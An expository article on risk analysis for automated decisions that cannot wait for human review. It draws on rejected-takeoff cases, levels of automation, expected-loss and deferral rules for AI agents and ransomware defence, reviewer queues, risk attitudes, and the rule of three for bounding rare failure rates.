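# Risk analysis for automated decisions that cannot wait for human review

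## When a decision has to be made before a person can review it

Some automated systems make decisions that take effect before a person could check them. A car brakes for a pedestrian, a defibrillator shocks a heart, and security software cuts a hacked computer off from its network. An AI agent, a program in which an AI model works through a task by issuing commands to a computer, may issue hundreds of them while its user is doing something else. Risk analysis for such decisions estimates how often they will be wrong and how much harm the errors will do. It must also specify in advance what the system may do alone, what it should do when it shouldn't make the decision itself, and when it should ask a person.

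Even trained airline pilots already at the controls can have very little time to decide whether to abandon a takeoff. On October 28, 2016, the right engine of American Airlines Flight 383 broke apart as the Boeing 767 accelerated through 130 knots on a runway in Chicago. One fragment, which weighed more than 56 pounds, tore through the wing, cut the main fuel line and pierced a fuel tank, according to *Rejected takeoffs*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. The aircraft had nearly reached V1, the speed after which the remaining runway may be too short for a stop. The crew recognised the failure and began to stop the aircraft. Pilots in this position have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping, and pull back the throttles, according to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003).

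### Time budget and review time

The time budget for a decision runs from the first sign that it is needed to the last moment when acting still helps. Review time is the time it takes to reach a person, plus any wait in a queue, plus the time that person needs to understand the case, decide and act. When review time exceeds the time budget, a person cannot review the decision in time. Standards for nuclear plants use the same comparison to set minimum times for human action.

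During takeoff, V1 is the latest point at which a pilot can begin the first action to stop the aircraft, so the decision to stop has to come earlier. Many pilots think V1 is when they should start deciding, which the *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*, part of a training package whose development Boeing led, lists as a misconception. Near V1, a heavy jet typically covers 200 to 300 feet and gains 3 to 6 knots every second, so if an engine fails 6 knots below V1, the pilot has one to two seconds to decide and begin stopping.

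Certification rules allow at least one second for recognising an engine failure. But the test pilots who fly the certification runs know that an engine is about to fail, unlike pilots on ordinary flights. *Rejecting a takeoff after V1…why does it (still) happen?* (Van Es, 2010), a study for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, gathered measurements from conditions closer to ordinary flights. In one of these, a 1970 Qantas simulator experiment, nobody told the pilots that an engine would fail just before V1. The first call came within two seconds of the failure in 86% of cases. The pilot then took two seconds or more to react to the call in 35% of cases, and over four seconds in 17%.

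A designer has to compare the slowest review times, not the typical ones, with the shortest time available for a decision, because a reviewer who usually answers in a second and a half will sometimes take four. The *Pilot Guide* describes a crew who noticed a vibration at 120 knots and took four to eight seconds to begin stopping, by which time they had just passed V1. Two tyres had failed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 35 knots and was destroyed.

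### Three reasons for leaving the person out

Too little time is the plainest reason, and extra staff do nothing to cure it. A second pilot cannot lengthen the runway.

Another reason is that decisions can arrive faster than people can review them. Suppose an AI agent proposes a command every ten seconds and a reviewer needs thirty seconds for each. After an hour the agent has proposed 360 commands and the reviewer has dealt with 120, so the newest command faces a two-hour wait. None of these decisions was urgent at first, but the newest can't be reviewed in time if it has to be made within two hours. Adding reviewers would shorten the wait but cost more money. It would also help to review only a selection of commands, or to use a permission checker, a separate program (usually an AI model) that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of a person.

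Overloaded reviewers may also keep their role but stop reviewing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to override it, but heavy workloads, limited training and unclear guidelines kept them from using that authority effectively, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

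The remaining reason is that the machine may have no connection to a reviewer. A submersible without a cable has to carry its instructions. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, noted that such craft had been limited to simple pre-programmed or target-seeking paths. He proposed a display that predicted the vehicle's movement, so that an operator could steer it even with slow and infrequent pictures. The remedy for a missing connection is a better link or, failing that, better instructions before departure.

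### Levels of automation

Research on undersea vehicles also produced the best-known scale of how much a machine does by itself. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In plain words, and with a column added for what follows if the person stays silent, the ten levels are:

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does not respond |
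|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task | No action |
| 2 | Lists the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
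| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | The computer acts |

For urgent decisions, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when a person does not respond. At level 5, the system does not act if the person is asleep, busy or unreachable, which is safe when waiting is harmless but disastrous when an aircraft is about to hit a mountain. At level 6, the system acts even if the person does not respond. Inagaki also places the boundary of human authority between these levels, since the person has the final say up to level 5 but is not guaranteed it from level 6 upward. His example is an automatic system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up and, if the pilot does not respond,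 takes control and avoids the ground.

At level 7, the system acts without waiting. The person learns of the action afterwards and can only repair or reverse it, which makes level 7 far more tolerable for isolating a computer than for firing a weapon. Level 6 can amount to the same thing in practice, for example when a person has two seconds to veto an action but needs twenty to understand the case.

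Moving up the scale can involve a trade-off. Inagaki and two colleagues used computer simulations to compare levels 5, 6 and 7 in an emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operators. The simulations relied on assumed reliabilities for people and machines, so they don't show which level a real control room should use.

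Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the scale predicts human performance well enough to help designers. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never meant the scale as design guidance. The boundary between levels 5 and 6 is still fairly sound despite this criticism, because it depends on what the machine does by default and doesn't predict how people perform.

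Discussions of AI often use a shorter set of terms. A person is in the loop when each decision needs that person's approval, on the loop when the person watches and can stop the system, and out of the loop when no person can affect the decision in time. Level 5 puts a person in the loop, and level 6 puts a person on the loop if the veto period is longer than the review time. At level 7 and above, the person is out of the loop for that decision, though perhaps not for the next one.

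Phrases such as "in the loop" are unclear unless the speaker specifies which decision they refer to. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, points out that "loop" can refer to anything from high-level strategy to a single real-time task. A user who approves an AI agent's assignment without approving any of its commands is in the loop only for the assignment. The label also affects who gets blamed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight often fails for reasons the overseer can't control, and that the law should avoid making the overseer a scapegoat.

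### Risk and the two kinds of error

Risk depends on the probability of an error, its severity and the number of decisions. A person who makes ten decisions is unlikely to make an error that occurs once in 10,000, but a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will make it once a day on average.

There are two ways to be wrong. A miss is a failure to act, or to block something, when that was necessary. A false alarm is acting, or blocking, when it was not. If a system makes *n* decisions, with probabilities *p*(miss) and *p*(false alarm) for each decision and average costs *c*(miss) and *c*(false alarm), the expected loss is

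*n* × [*p*(miss) × *c*(miss) + *p*(false alarm) × *c*(false alarm)].

Crews rejected 143,000 of about 430 million takeoffs between 1958 and 2003, or one in 3,000, according to a review reported by the aviation news outlet AIN (2015). Of those rejections, 97 ended in a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft, which is about one rejection in 1,500, or one takeoff in 4.4 million. By the end of 1990, according to the *Pilot Guide*, 46 overrun accidents after rejected takeoffs had killed more than 400 people.

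An overall error rate that mixes easy cases with hard ones can be accurate and still mislead anyone who has to decide in a hard one. According to *Takeoff Safety*, a set of ICAO training slides, only 2% of rejected takeoffs begin above 120 knots, but most overruns come from that 2%. If all 97 bad outcomes were in that group, about one in thirty high-speed rejections ended badly, roughly fifty times the overall rate.

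In the takeoff decision, the action is stopping, so a false alarm is a stop when the aircraft could have flown safely. One crew rejected a takeoff four knots above V1 because the copilot's side window had opened, and the aircraft overran the runway, hit a blast fence and caught fire. A miss is continuing the takeoff in an aircraft that cannot fly. The *Pilot Guide* reports that this has happened on virtually no airline flight on record.

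Most of the recorded accidents seem to have followed false alarms. According to the ICAO slides, continuing the takeoff would have avoided 52% of the 97 events. Van Es studied 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. For 1994 to 2008, he judged 44% of the decisions wrong and 32% right, and could not classify the rest. He made those judgments in hindsight, and most of the pilots had believed they were choosing correctly. The 44% also does not show how often pilots misjudge such alarms in general, because the sample contains only late rejections that ended badly. Public records rarely include crews who continue with a burst tyre and land normally.

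### Threshold, escalation and fallback

A threshold is the estimated probability or measured value at which a system changes what it does. Many airlines set one at 80 or 100 knots during takeoff. The crew stops for any failure or warning below that speed, but above it only for an engine failure, a fire, or if the aircraft seems unsafe to fly, because a needless stop becomes more dangerous as speed rises. Most modern aircraft have a similar threshold for alarms, suppressing many system warnings between about 80 knots and a height of 1,500 feet so that the crew has fewer decisions to make in little time.

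Escalation means passing a decision to a person, or to a slower and more careful check, which uses up some of the time available for the decision. Many airlines let only the captain reject a takeoff, so when the first officer is flying, the captain has to take control first. American accident investigators have suggested that this handover causes delay. Skipping it may be no better, because in a Boeing simulator study, stops that the first officer both called and carried out left the least spare runway. That finding rested on only six trials, with an experienced captain playing the first officer, but Boeing grew more confident in leaving the decision to the captain after further tests with real airline crews.

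A fallback is what the system does when it should not carry out its normal decision and nobody is available. For an aircraft that has passed V1 during takeoff, the fallback is to keep going. This is usually safer than stopping, but only because engineers have prepared for it. Certification rules require that an aircraft that loses an engine just before V1 can still accelerate, lift off and clear the end of the runway by 35 feet.

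Even a well-prepared fallback has exceptions. On March 8, 2017, in Michigan, the captain of an MD-83 could not raise the nose seconds after reaching the decision speed (V1), and called "abort". ISHN's *Flight crew praised for handling of runway emergency* (2019) reports that the aircraft left the runway at about 115 mph and crossed 950 feet of safety area. Investigators traced the failure to an undetected mechanical fault. A machine that followed the rule to continue after V1 based on speed alone would have continued the takeoff when it should have aborted. Pilots learn an exception for an aircraft that cannot fly, but an automatic system can apply it only if a sensor or calculation detects that condition in time. Inagaki's mathematical model of the takeoff decision examines when the pilot and when the computer should have authority.

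### Trust and reliability

A person's trust in a system can differ from the system's reliability, which is how often it performs correctly under stated conditions. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Distrust also has drawbacks, since a pilot who ignores a correct warning gains nothing from the sensor.

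Trust in a system is justified when people's reliance on it matches the evidence for its reliability in the conditions where they use it. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Any number of uneventful miles in ordinary light would have been little evidence of how the system would perform in those conditions.

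When there is too little time for a person to review a decision, nobody can adjust their trust in the system case by case, as a doctor with an hour to spare can by doubting a machine's suggestion and ordering another test. The designers and operators have to decide beforehand how far to rely on the system. They need evidence about how likely errors are and how much harm they would do, what happens when the system should not decide, and when it should ask a person, given that asking also takes time.

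## Decision theory of acting, asking or doing nothing

Decision theory ranks actions by expected loss, which is the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. When a decision may not be able to wait, the options are to act now, do nothing, or ask a person, which takes time.

For example, a program might watch office computers for ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The program estimates the probability *p* that an attack has begun on a given computer, and it can isolate that computer from the network. Isolating a healthy computer costs *F* = 2,000 in lost work, and an unstopped attack costs *L* = 50,000. Isolating a computer under attack stops the damage at once and costs nothing extra. The figures are invented, and the currency doesn't matter.

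When nobody is available to ask, isolating a computer costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and doing nothing costs *pL*, where *p* is the probability of an attack, *F* is the cost of a needless isolation and *L* is the cost of an attack. Isolating therefore costs less on average when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *L*). An attack costs 25 times as much as a needless isolation, so this threshold is 3.8%, and the program should isolate even a computer that is 96% likely to be healthy.

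### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should have the job of detecting failures. It requires the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm for each of them, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability, meaning how often a failure is really present. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected loss per case is

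prior × miss rate × *L* + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate × *F*,

and the job goes to whichever of the two has the smaller loss.

Suppose a human reviewer misses 10% of real attacks and wrongly isolates 10% of healthy computers, while the program misses 20% and wrongly isolates 2%. If 1% of suspicious cases are real attacks, the reviewer's errors cost an average of 248 per case and the program's cost 140, so the program should decide. If 10% are real attacks, the reviewer's errors cost 680 and the program's cost 1,036, so the reviewer should decide. The better choice switches at about 3.1%, even though the accuracy of each stays the same.

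The criterion leaves out speed, as Parasuraman and Byrne noted in a 2002 chapter excerpted by Taylor & Francis. Speed can reverse the result. If damage grows by 1,000 for each minute the reviewer takes, the reviewer's advantage in the 10% case disappears after about four minutes.

### Who should decide to stop a takeoff

Inagaki's model of the rejected takeoff adds the missing time limit. In the model, a sensor reports an engine failure during the takeoff run, but the report can be false. The pilot can also misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms, or can hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is true. The losses from wrong and late decisions depend on the circumstances. Inagaki then compares the expected losses, given that the alert has sounded, under pilot authority and under computer authority.

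The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation. Inagaki therefore concludes that the pilot and the computer must trade authority as the situation changes, rather than one of them always making the decision.

The reasoning is similar to that in the ransomware comparison. At low speed, a mistaken stop does little harm, and the pilot has time to use information that the sensor does not provide. Near V1, a second of hesitation can use up the remaining time, so even a fallible computer may do better than the pilot. The proof does not give the speed at which authority should pass from the pilot to the computer. Calculating it would require real figures for sensor errors, pilot errors and the harm from each outcome.

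An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misjudge which applies. Inagaki proved that if pilots are to keep authority at all times, the display must support the decision directly, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments he ran with two colleagues, better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than trading authority did.

One objection to handing authority to a machine at V1 is that the pilot would be answerable for a choice that the pilot did not make. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports her argument that a pilot can delegate authority to a machine, and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe flight. American rules hold the pilot in command responsible however much automation is in use. This is a strong argument for changing who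 answers for the decision, but it doesn't show that the pilot would decide better in the last second.

Leaving the final decision to the pilot can also lead to accidents. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the collision of two aircraft over southern Germany in July 2002. Their collision-avoidance systems, which could only advise, told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but both descended. One collision isn't enough to decide who should have authority, because such systems also give unnecessary advice, and when a crew rightly ignores it, there is no accident to count. Inagaki's compromise is a "level 6.5" on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, at which the computer acts without waiting for a veto but tells the person what it is about to do, to avoid surprise.

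### Chow's rule for passing a case on

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion assigns a whole class of decisions to a person or a machine, whereas Chow's reject rule, published in 1970, applies to each decision separately. It covers classifiers, programs that assign each case to a category, that can also decline to answer. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of *c*, the classifier should decline whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is no higher than 1 − *c*.

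With two categories, the classifier declines when the probability of the first lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the classifier answers only if that probability is above 80% or below 20%. The paper also points out that the classifier needs to know only which side of the threshold a case falls on. Probabilities of 88% and 96% therefore lead to the same decision.

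In the modern version, declining means paying for a human review. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, derives it for a program that sorts legal cases. Deciding alone costs the price of an error multiplied by the chance of one, while a review has a fixed price. The program should therefore decide alone when its calibrated confidence exceeds

1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

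If an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the program should decide alone when its answer has more than a 95% chance of being correct. Saka also notes that the threshold differs between the two possible answers when one mistake is worse than the other.

The ransomware program needs two thresholds for that reason. If a review costs *c* = 50, the program should isolate a computer without asking only if its estimated probability of an attack is above 1 − 50/2,000, or 97.5%. It should leave the computer alone without asking only if that probability is below 50/50,000, or 0.1%. Between these thresholds, it should ask. The range is this wide because the calculation assumes a reviewer who is always right and answers instantly.

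### Adding the cost of delay

A real reviewer takes *t* minutes, during which the damage from a real attack grows by 1,000 a minute. Suppose the reviewer also misses a fraction *m* of real attacks and confirms a fraction *f* of false ones, both 10%. The three expected costs are:

- isolate at once: (1 − *p*)*F*
- do nothing: *pL*
- ask: *p*[(1 − *m*) × 1,000*t* + *mL*] + (1 − *p*)*fF* + *c*

The bracketed part of the last line covers real attacks. The reviewer catches 90% of them, after *t* minutes of damage, and misses the other 10%, which run their full course. The next term is the cost of healthy computers that the reviewer wrongly isolates, and the last is the price of the review. With the figures filled in, asking costs 250 + *p*(900*t* + 4,800).

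Asking beats doing nothing when that sum is below 50,000*p*, which gives the lower threshold:

*p* > 250 ÷ (45,200 − 900*t*).

Asking beats isolating when the sum is below 2,000(1 − *p*), which gives the upper one:

*p* < 1,750 ÷ (6,800 + 900*t*).

If the reviewer takes 1 minute, the program should ask when *p* is between about 0.6% and 22.7%. At 10 minutes, the range is 0.7% to 11.1%. The longer delay barely raises the lower threshold but roughly halves the upper one, because waiting does the most harm when the attack is probably real. At 43 minutes, the thresholds meet at 3.8%, where the program would switch from doing nothing to isolating if it could not ask. With longer delays, asking never has the lowest expected loss, even though the reviewer is still right nine times out of ten and the attack has not yet done all its damage.

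The fall in the upper threshold from 97.5% to 22.7% comes mostly from the reviewer's errors rather than the first minute of delay. A reviewer who answered instantly but made the same errors would lower the threshold to 25.7%. Missing 10% of attacks adds an average of 5,000 to the cost of each real attack, as much as five minutes of delay. Such a reviewer doesn't help when an attack is more likely. If *p* is above about 26.5% and the reviewer declares the computer healthy, the chance of an attack is still above 3.8%, so the program should isolate the computer anyway. The review then has no value, however fast it is, because it can't change the action.

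The cost of a review therefore has to vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general form of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining depends on the case. For the ransomware program, the delay part of that cost is 900*tp*, so a ten-minute wait adds 90 when *p* is 1% and 1,800 when it is 20%.

Sometimes the program could also look for more evidence itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies an AI agent that lacks one piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost of asking, which is the fee for the person's answer plus the cost of the expected wait. A security program could use the same test before running another scan, counting the damage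 that builds up during the scan as part of its cost.

### When a queue forms

So far *t* has been fixed, but in practice it depends on how many cases the program sends, because each one may have to wait for those ahead of it. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and the length of each review varies at random around an average. If the reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour and λ arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to verdict is 60 ÷ (20 − λ) minutes.

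| Cases sent per hour | Average review time | Ask when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 0.6% and 14.3% |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 0.7% and 9.9% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 1.4% and 5.2% |
| about 18.6 | 43 minutes | never |

At 18.6 cases an hour the reviewer is still idle 7% of the time, so a manager might think the staffing is adequate. The table assumes that damage keeps growing throughout the wait. If damage stops growing at 50,000, the longest waits do less harm than the average implies, and asking can be worthwhile up to about 19.6 cases an hour.

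A program that can see the queue should use the number of cases ahead, rather than the average, to estimate the time. Each case ahead adds about three minutes. With 13 cases ahead, the expected time is 42 minutes, and asking can still be slightly better than deciding alone. With 14, it is 45 minutes, and the program should decide alone.

Even this rule sends too many cases to review, because it counts only the delay to the new case. At 15 cases an hour, an extra case waits 12 minutes and adds 36 minutes to the combined waits of other cases. If 5% of the cases in the queue are real attacks, those 36 minutes cost about 1,600, compared with 50 for the review itself. The program would then do better not to send the extra case, whatever its value of *p*. At 10 cases an hour, the delay to other cases adds a cost of only 270, and the range of *p* in which asking is best shrinks from 0.6–14.3% to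 1.3–12.1%.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call this hidden burden the shadow price of capacity. They prove that as the backlog grows, a program should require a higher estimated risk before sending a case to a person. In their model, a program that becomes less reliable than usual should send more cases, provided the added risk of its errors outweighs the added congestion. However, the queue is already growing fastest during such periods.

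*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) gives a rule for language models that can pass questions to an expert. The model should ask when its accuracy is below 1 − (marginal cost of asking ÷ cost of an error), where the marginal cost includes the congestion the question will cause. In the paper's experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The expert finishes a question in 35% of rounds. If there were no delay, the model should ask whenever its accuracy is below 75%. Delay lowers this threshold to about 69% at most, and it falls further as the queue grows.

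Saketos and colleagues also count a benefit that the ransomware formula leaves out, which is the information that asking provides for later decisions. The program learns whether it was right only on the questions it sends to the expert. If it becomes confident too early, it stops asking and never finds out that it was wrong. They therefore have it use a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy until enough answers have come back. They do not rely on the model's stated confidence, and a version that did had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of their best method on a set of medical questions. Their calculations assume that the expert is always right, which overstates the value of asking.

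Overload may also make reviewers less reliable. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who glance at each AI output and decide whether to check it properly. As the queue grows, each minute of checking delays more work, so they check fewer outputs. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), each extra request tires the reviewer, and beyond some point sending more cases makes the outcome less safe. Both results come from models, not from observing people at work. If overload raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% in the ransomware formula, the upper threshold for a one-minute review would fall from 22.7% to 10%.

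### What to do when reviewers cannot keep up

Suppose a company's safety rule requires a person to review every case above some level of risk. Wang and Rachev prove that if such cases arrive faster on average than the reviewers can handle them, either the queue grows without limit or the program breaks the rule, whatever threshold it uses for asking a person. To avoid both, the company can hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases. Waymo's remote staff faced a backlog of requests from driverless cars in San Francisco.

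*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses a simpler test than expected cost, under which asking has failed if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. The designer must then add staff, send fewer cases, block that type of action, or have the system treat the action as denied. Denial is a suitable default for an agent asking to delete files. But if the ransomware-defense program is denied permission to isolate a computer, a possible attack can continue, so the default has to depend on whether acting or not acting is more dangerous.

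*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds it. This works well for routine commands from AI agents, because paused agents stop producing new cases. A security team cannot pause attackers, so it would have to add reviewers or send fewer cases to review. Sending fewer cases does not necessarily lower the detection rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a result in which directing human attention to selected cases, rather than spreading it over all of them, raised the detection rate by about 15% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

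### Costs that nobody can price

The most common objection to using expected cost is that the probabilities and costs are unknown. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises this objection to Chow's rule, which needs exact probabilities that are impossible to obtain in practice and costs that are usually unknown. The paper instead proposes limiting how often the classifier may decline to answer. This might suit a security team, which probably knows how many cases its reviewer can handle better than it knows what an attack would cost.

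Even if a team refuses to say how much worse an attack is than a needless isolation, its threshold for acting implies an answer. A program that isolates computers only when *p* is above 50% treats the two as equally bad, while one that isolates at 1% treats the attack as 99 times worse. Working out this ratio is a good check on a proposed threshold. People who could never agree on exactly how much worse it is to lose a patient file than an afternoon's work may still agree that it is more than twice as bad.

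Rough figures may also be enough. If the reviewer takes 10 minutes and the true cost of an attack is anywhere between 25,000 and 100,000, the upper threshold stays between 8.4% and 13.2%. A program that estimates *p* at 30% should isolate the computer anywhere in that range. The lower threshold is more sensitive, ranging from 0.3% to 1.8%, so an organisation with little time to estimate costs should concentrate on the cost of an attack that the program ignores.

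These methods help little when people refuse to weigh the outcomes against each other, as many do when one is lost work and the other is a death. They can instead set a fixed limit on the probability of death and minimise other losses among the actions that stay within it. This avoids trading lives for money case by case, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and a stricter limit still means accepting greater losses of other kinds.

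### Harm that nobody can undo

A 1% chance of losing 50,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 500. Treating them as equal seems wrong if the larger loss would end the business or include encrypted files that had no backup. Many designers therefore send every irreversible action to a person, however confident the program is. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent asks a person when its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget. The protocol in *A2H* (2026) likewise requires approval for deleting a database or transferring funds.

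Rules based only on whether an action is reversible are sensible when waiting is harmless, but doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an approval gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay does more harm than the action it holds up.

A better reply is to look for an action that someone can undo later. The ransomware program could isolate the computer immediately and then ask the reviewer whether to release it. Suppose a wrongful isolation costs 20 a minute, up to the full 2,000, and the reviewer takes 10 minutes. Asking before isolating then has the lowest expected cost only when *p* is between 0.7% and 2.0%. Between 2.0% and 23.7%, isolating first has the lowest expected cost. The reviewer does the same work either way, but isolating first prevents an attack from doing damage during the review.

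That option is unavailable when both choices are final. A pilot who tries to stop after V1 cannot recover the runway already used, and nobody can undo a defibrillator shock. In such cases the calculation has to include, from the start, the size of the irreversible loss and how strongly the people who would bear it want to avoid it.

### Whose attitude to risk

Two people can agree on the probability and size of every possible loss and still choose differently because their attitudes to risk differ. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, argues that there is no "right" attitude to risk, and that a system's attitude should match that of the person whose decision it is. She uses a standard measure from economics, based on a utility function *U* that gives the value a person places on each outcome. The ratio −*U*″/*U*′, where *U*′ and *U*″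 are the first and second derivatives, measures how strongly the person dislikes risk at a given outcome. A ratio of zero means that only the expected loss matters.

The effect can be large. A business owner whose ratio is constant at 1/25,000 would just about accept a coin toss to win 25,000 or lose 12,500. With nobody to ask, this owner should isolate a computer when *p* is above 1.3%, while an owner who cared only about expected cost would wait until 3.8%. If both bought a program with the same factory setting, that setting would be wrong for at least one of them.

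A large organisation has some reason to ignore risk aversion in small decisions, because good and bad outcomes average out over thousands of cases and extra caution in each would only add cost. This argument fails if many errors happen at once. One faulty update could make the program isolate every computer on the same morning, and the loss would then be far more than 2,000.

Paté-Cornell describes a patient whose mammogram and needle biopsy showed no cancer but left a slightly unclear image. An AI system recommended a surgical test. The patient was less risk averse than the system and knew more about her own health and family history. After a second medical opinion, she declined the test, and 25 years later she was still free of cancer. Her good outcome doesn't prove that she chose well, since a poor choice can also turn out well. The case matters because she had time to notice that she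 was less risk averse than the system and to refuse its advice.

When a decision takes effect before a person can review it, the attitude to risk has to be built into the system beforehand. Paté-Cornell imagines a knob in a driverless car that lets passengers set their own aversion to risk, and points out that a high tolerance might create a liability problem after a crash. Another difficulty is that pedestrians would share the risk without having any say in the setting.

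The expected cost formula has the same gap, because it adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. Suppose a security company pays compensation for every attack its program misses, while its customers bear the cost of wrongful isolations. If the company counts only its own costs, *F* is zero, and it minimizes its expected cost by setting the threshold to zero and isolating every computer on the slightest suspicion.

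Counting everyone's losses in full and making the company pay for both kinds of error would restore the 3.8% threshold. But the total loss could still be lowest when one group bears nearly all the harm, for instance if the program isolated one department's computers far more often than the rest. A separate limit on the risk to any one group can prevent this, though it raises the total loss somewhat. Compensation can also make up for a lost afternoon's work, but it is much less adequate for a pedestrian, who may not survive to receive it and whose risk somebody else chose.

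## Bounding the error rate and the possible loss

Calculating expected loss requires error rates, but the most harmful errors are often so rare that testing has never produced one. Testing without such an error still limits how high the rate is likely to be, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set that chance to 5%:

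(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature and reports that drug regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a new operation's lack of complications so far as proof that it is safe.

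Turned around, the rule gives the number of clean trials needed to support a claim:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Running time at one trial a second | Checking time at one minute a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 50 hours |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days | 50,000 hours |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 50 million hours |

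The last column is there because someone has to check whether each answer was right. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

These numbers assume that no trial fails. Supporting the claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials if there is one failure and about 6,300 if there are two. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for a system of about that quality and chooses the number of tests to limit both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one.

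Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited set, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, plenty for harms that occur once in 100 prompts but too few for harms that occur once in 1,000.

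Benchmarks also tend to include many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's rough correction divides the number of trials by 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2%.

The rule applies separately to each kind of case. If only 60 of an agent's 3,000 test cases involve a foreign currency, the bound for foreign-currency cases is about 5%, even though the overall bound is 0.1%.

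### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure.

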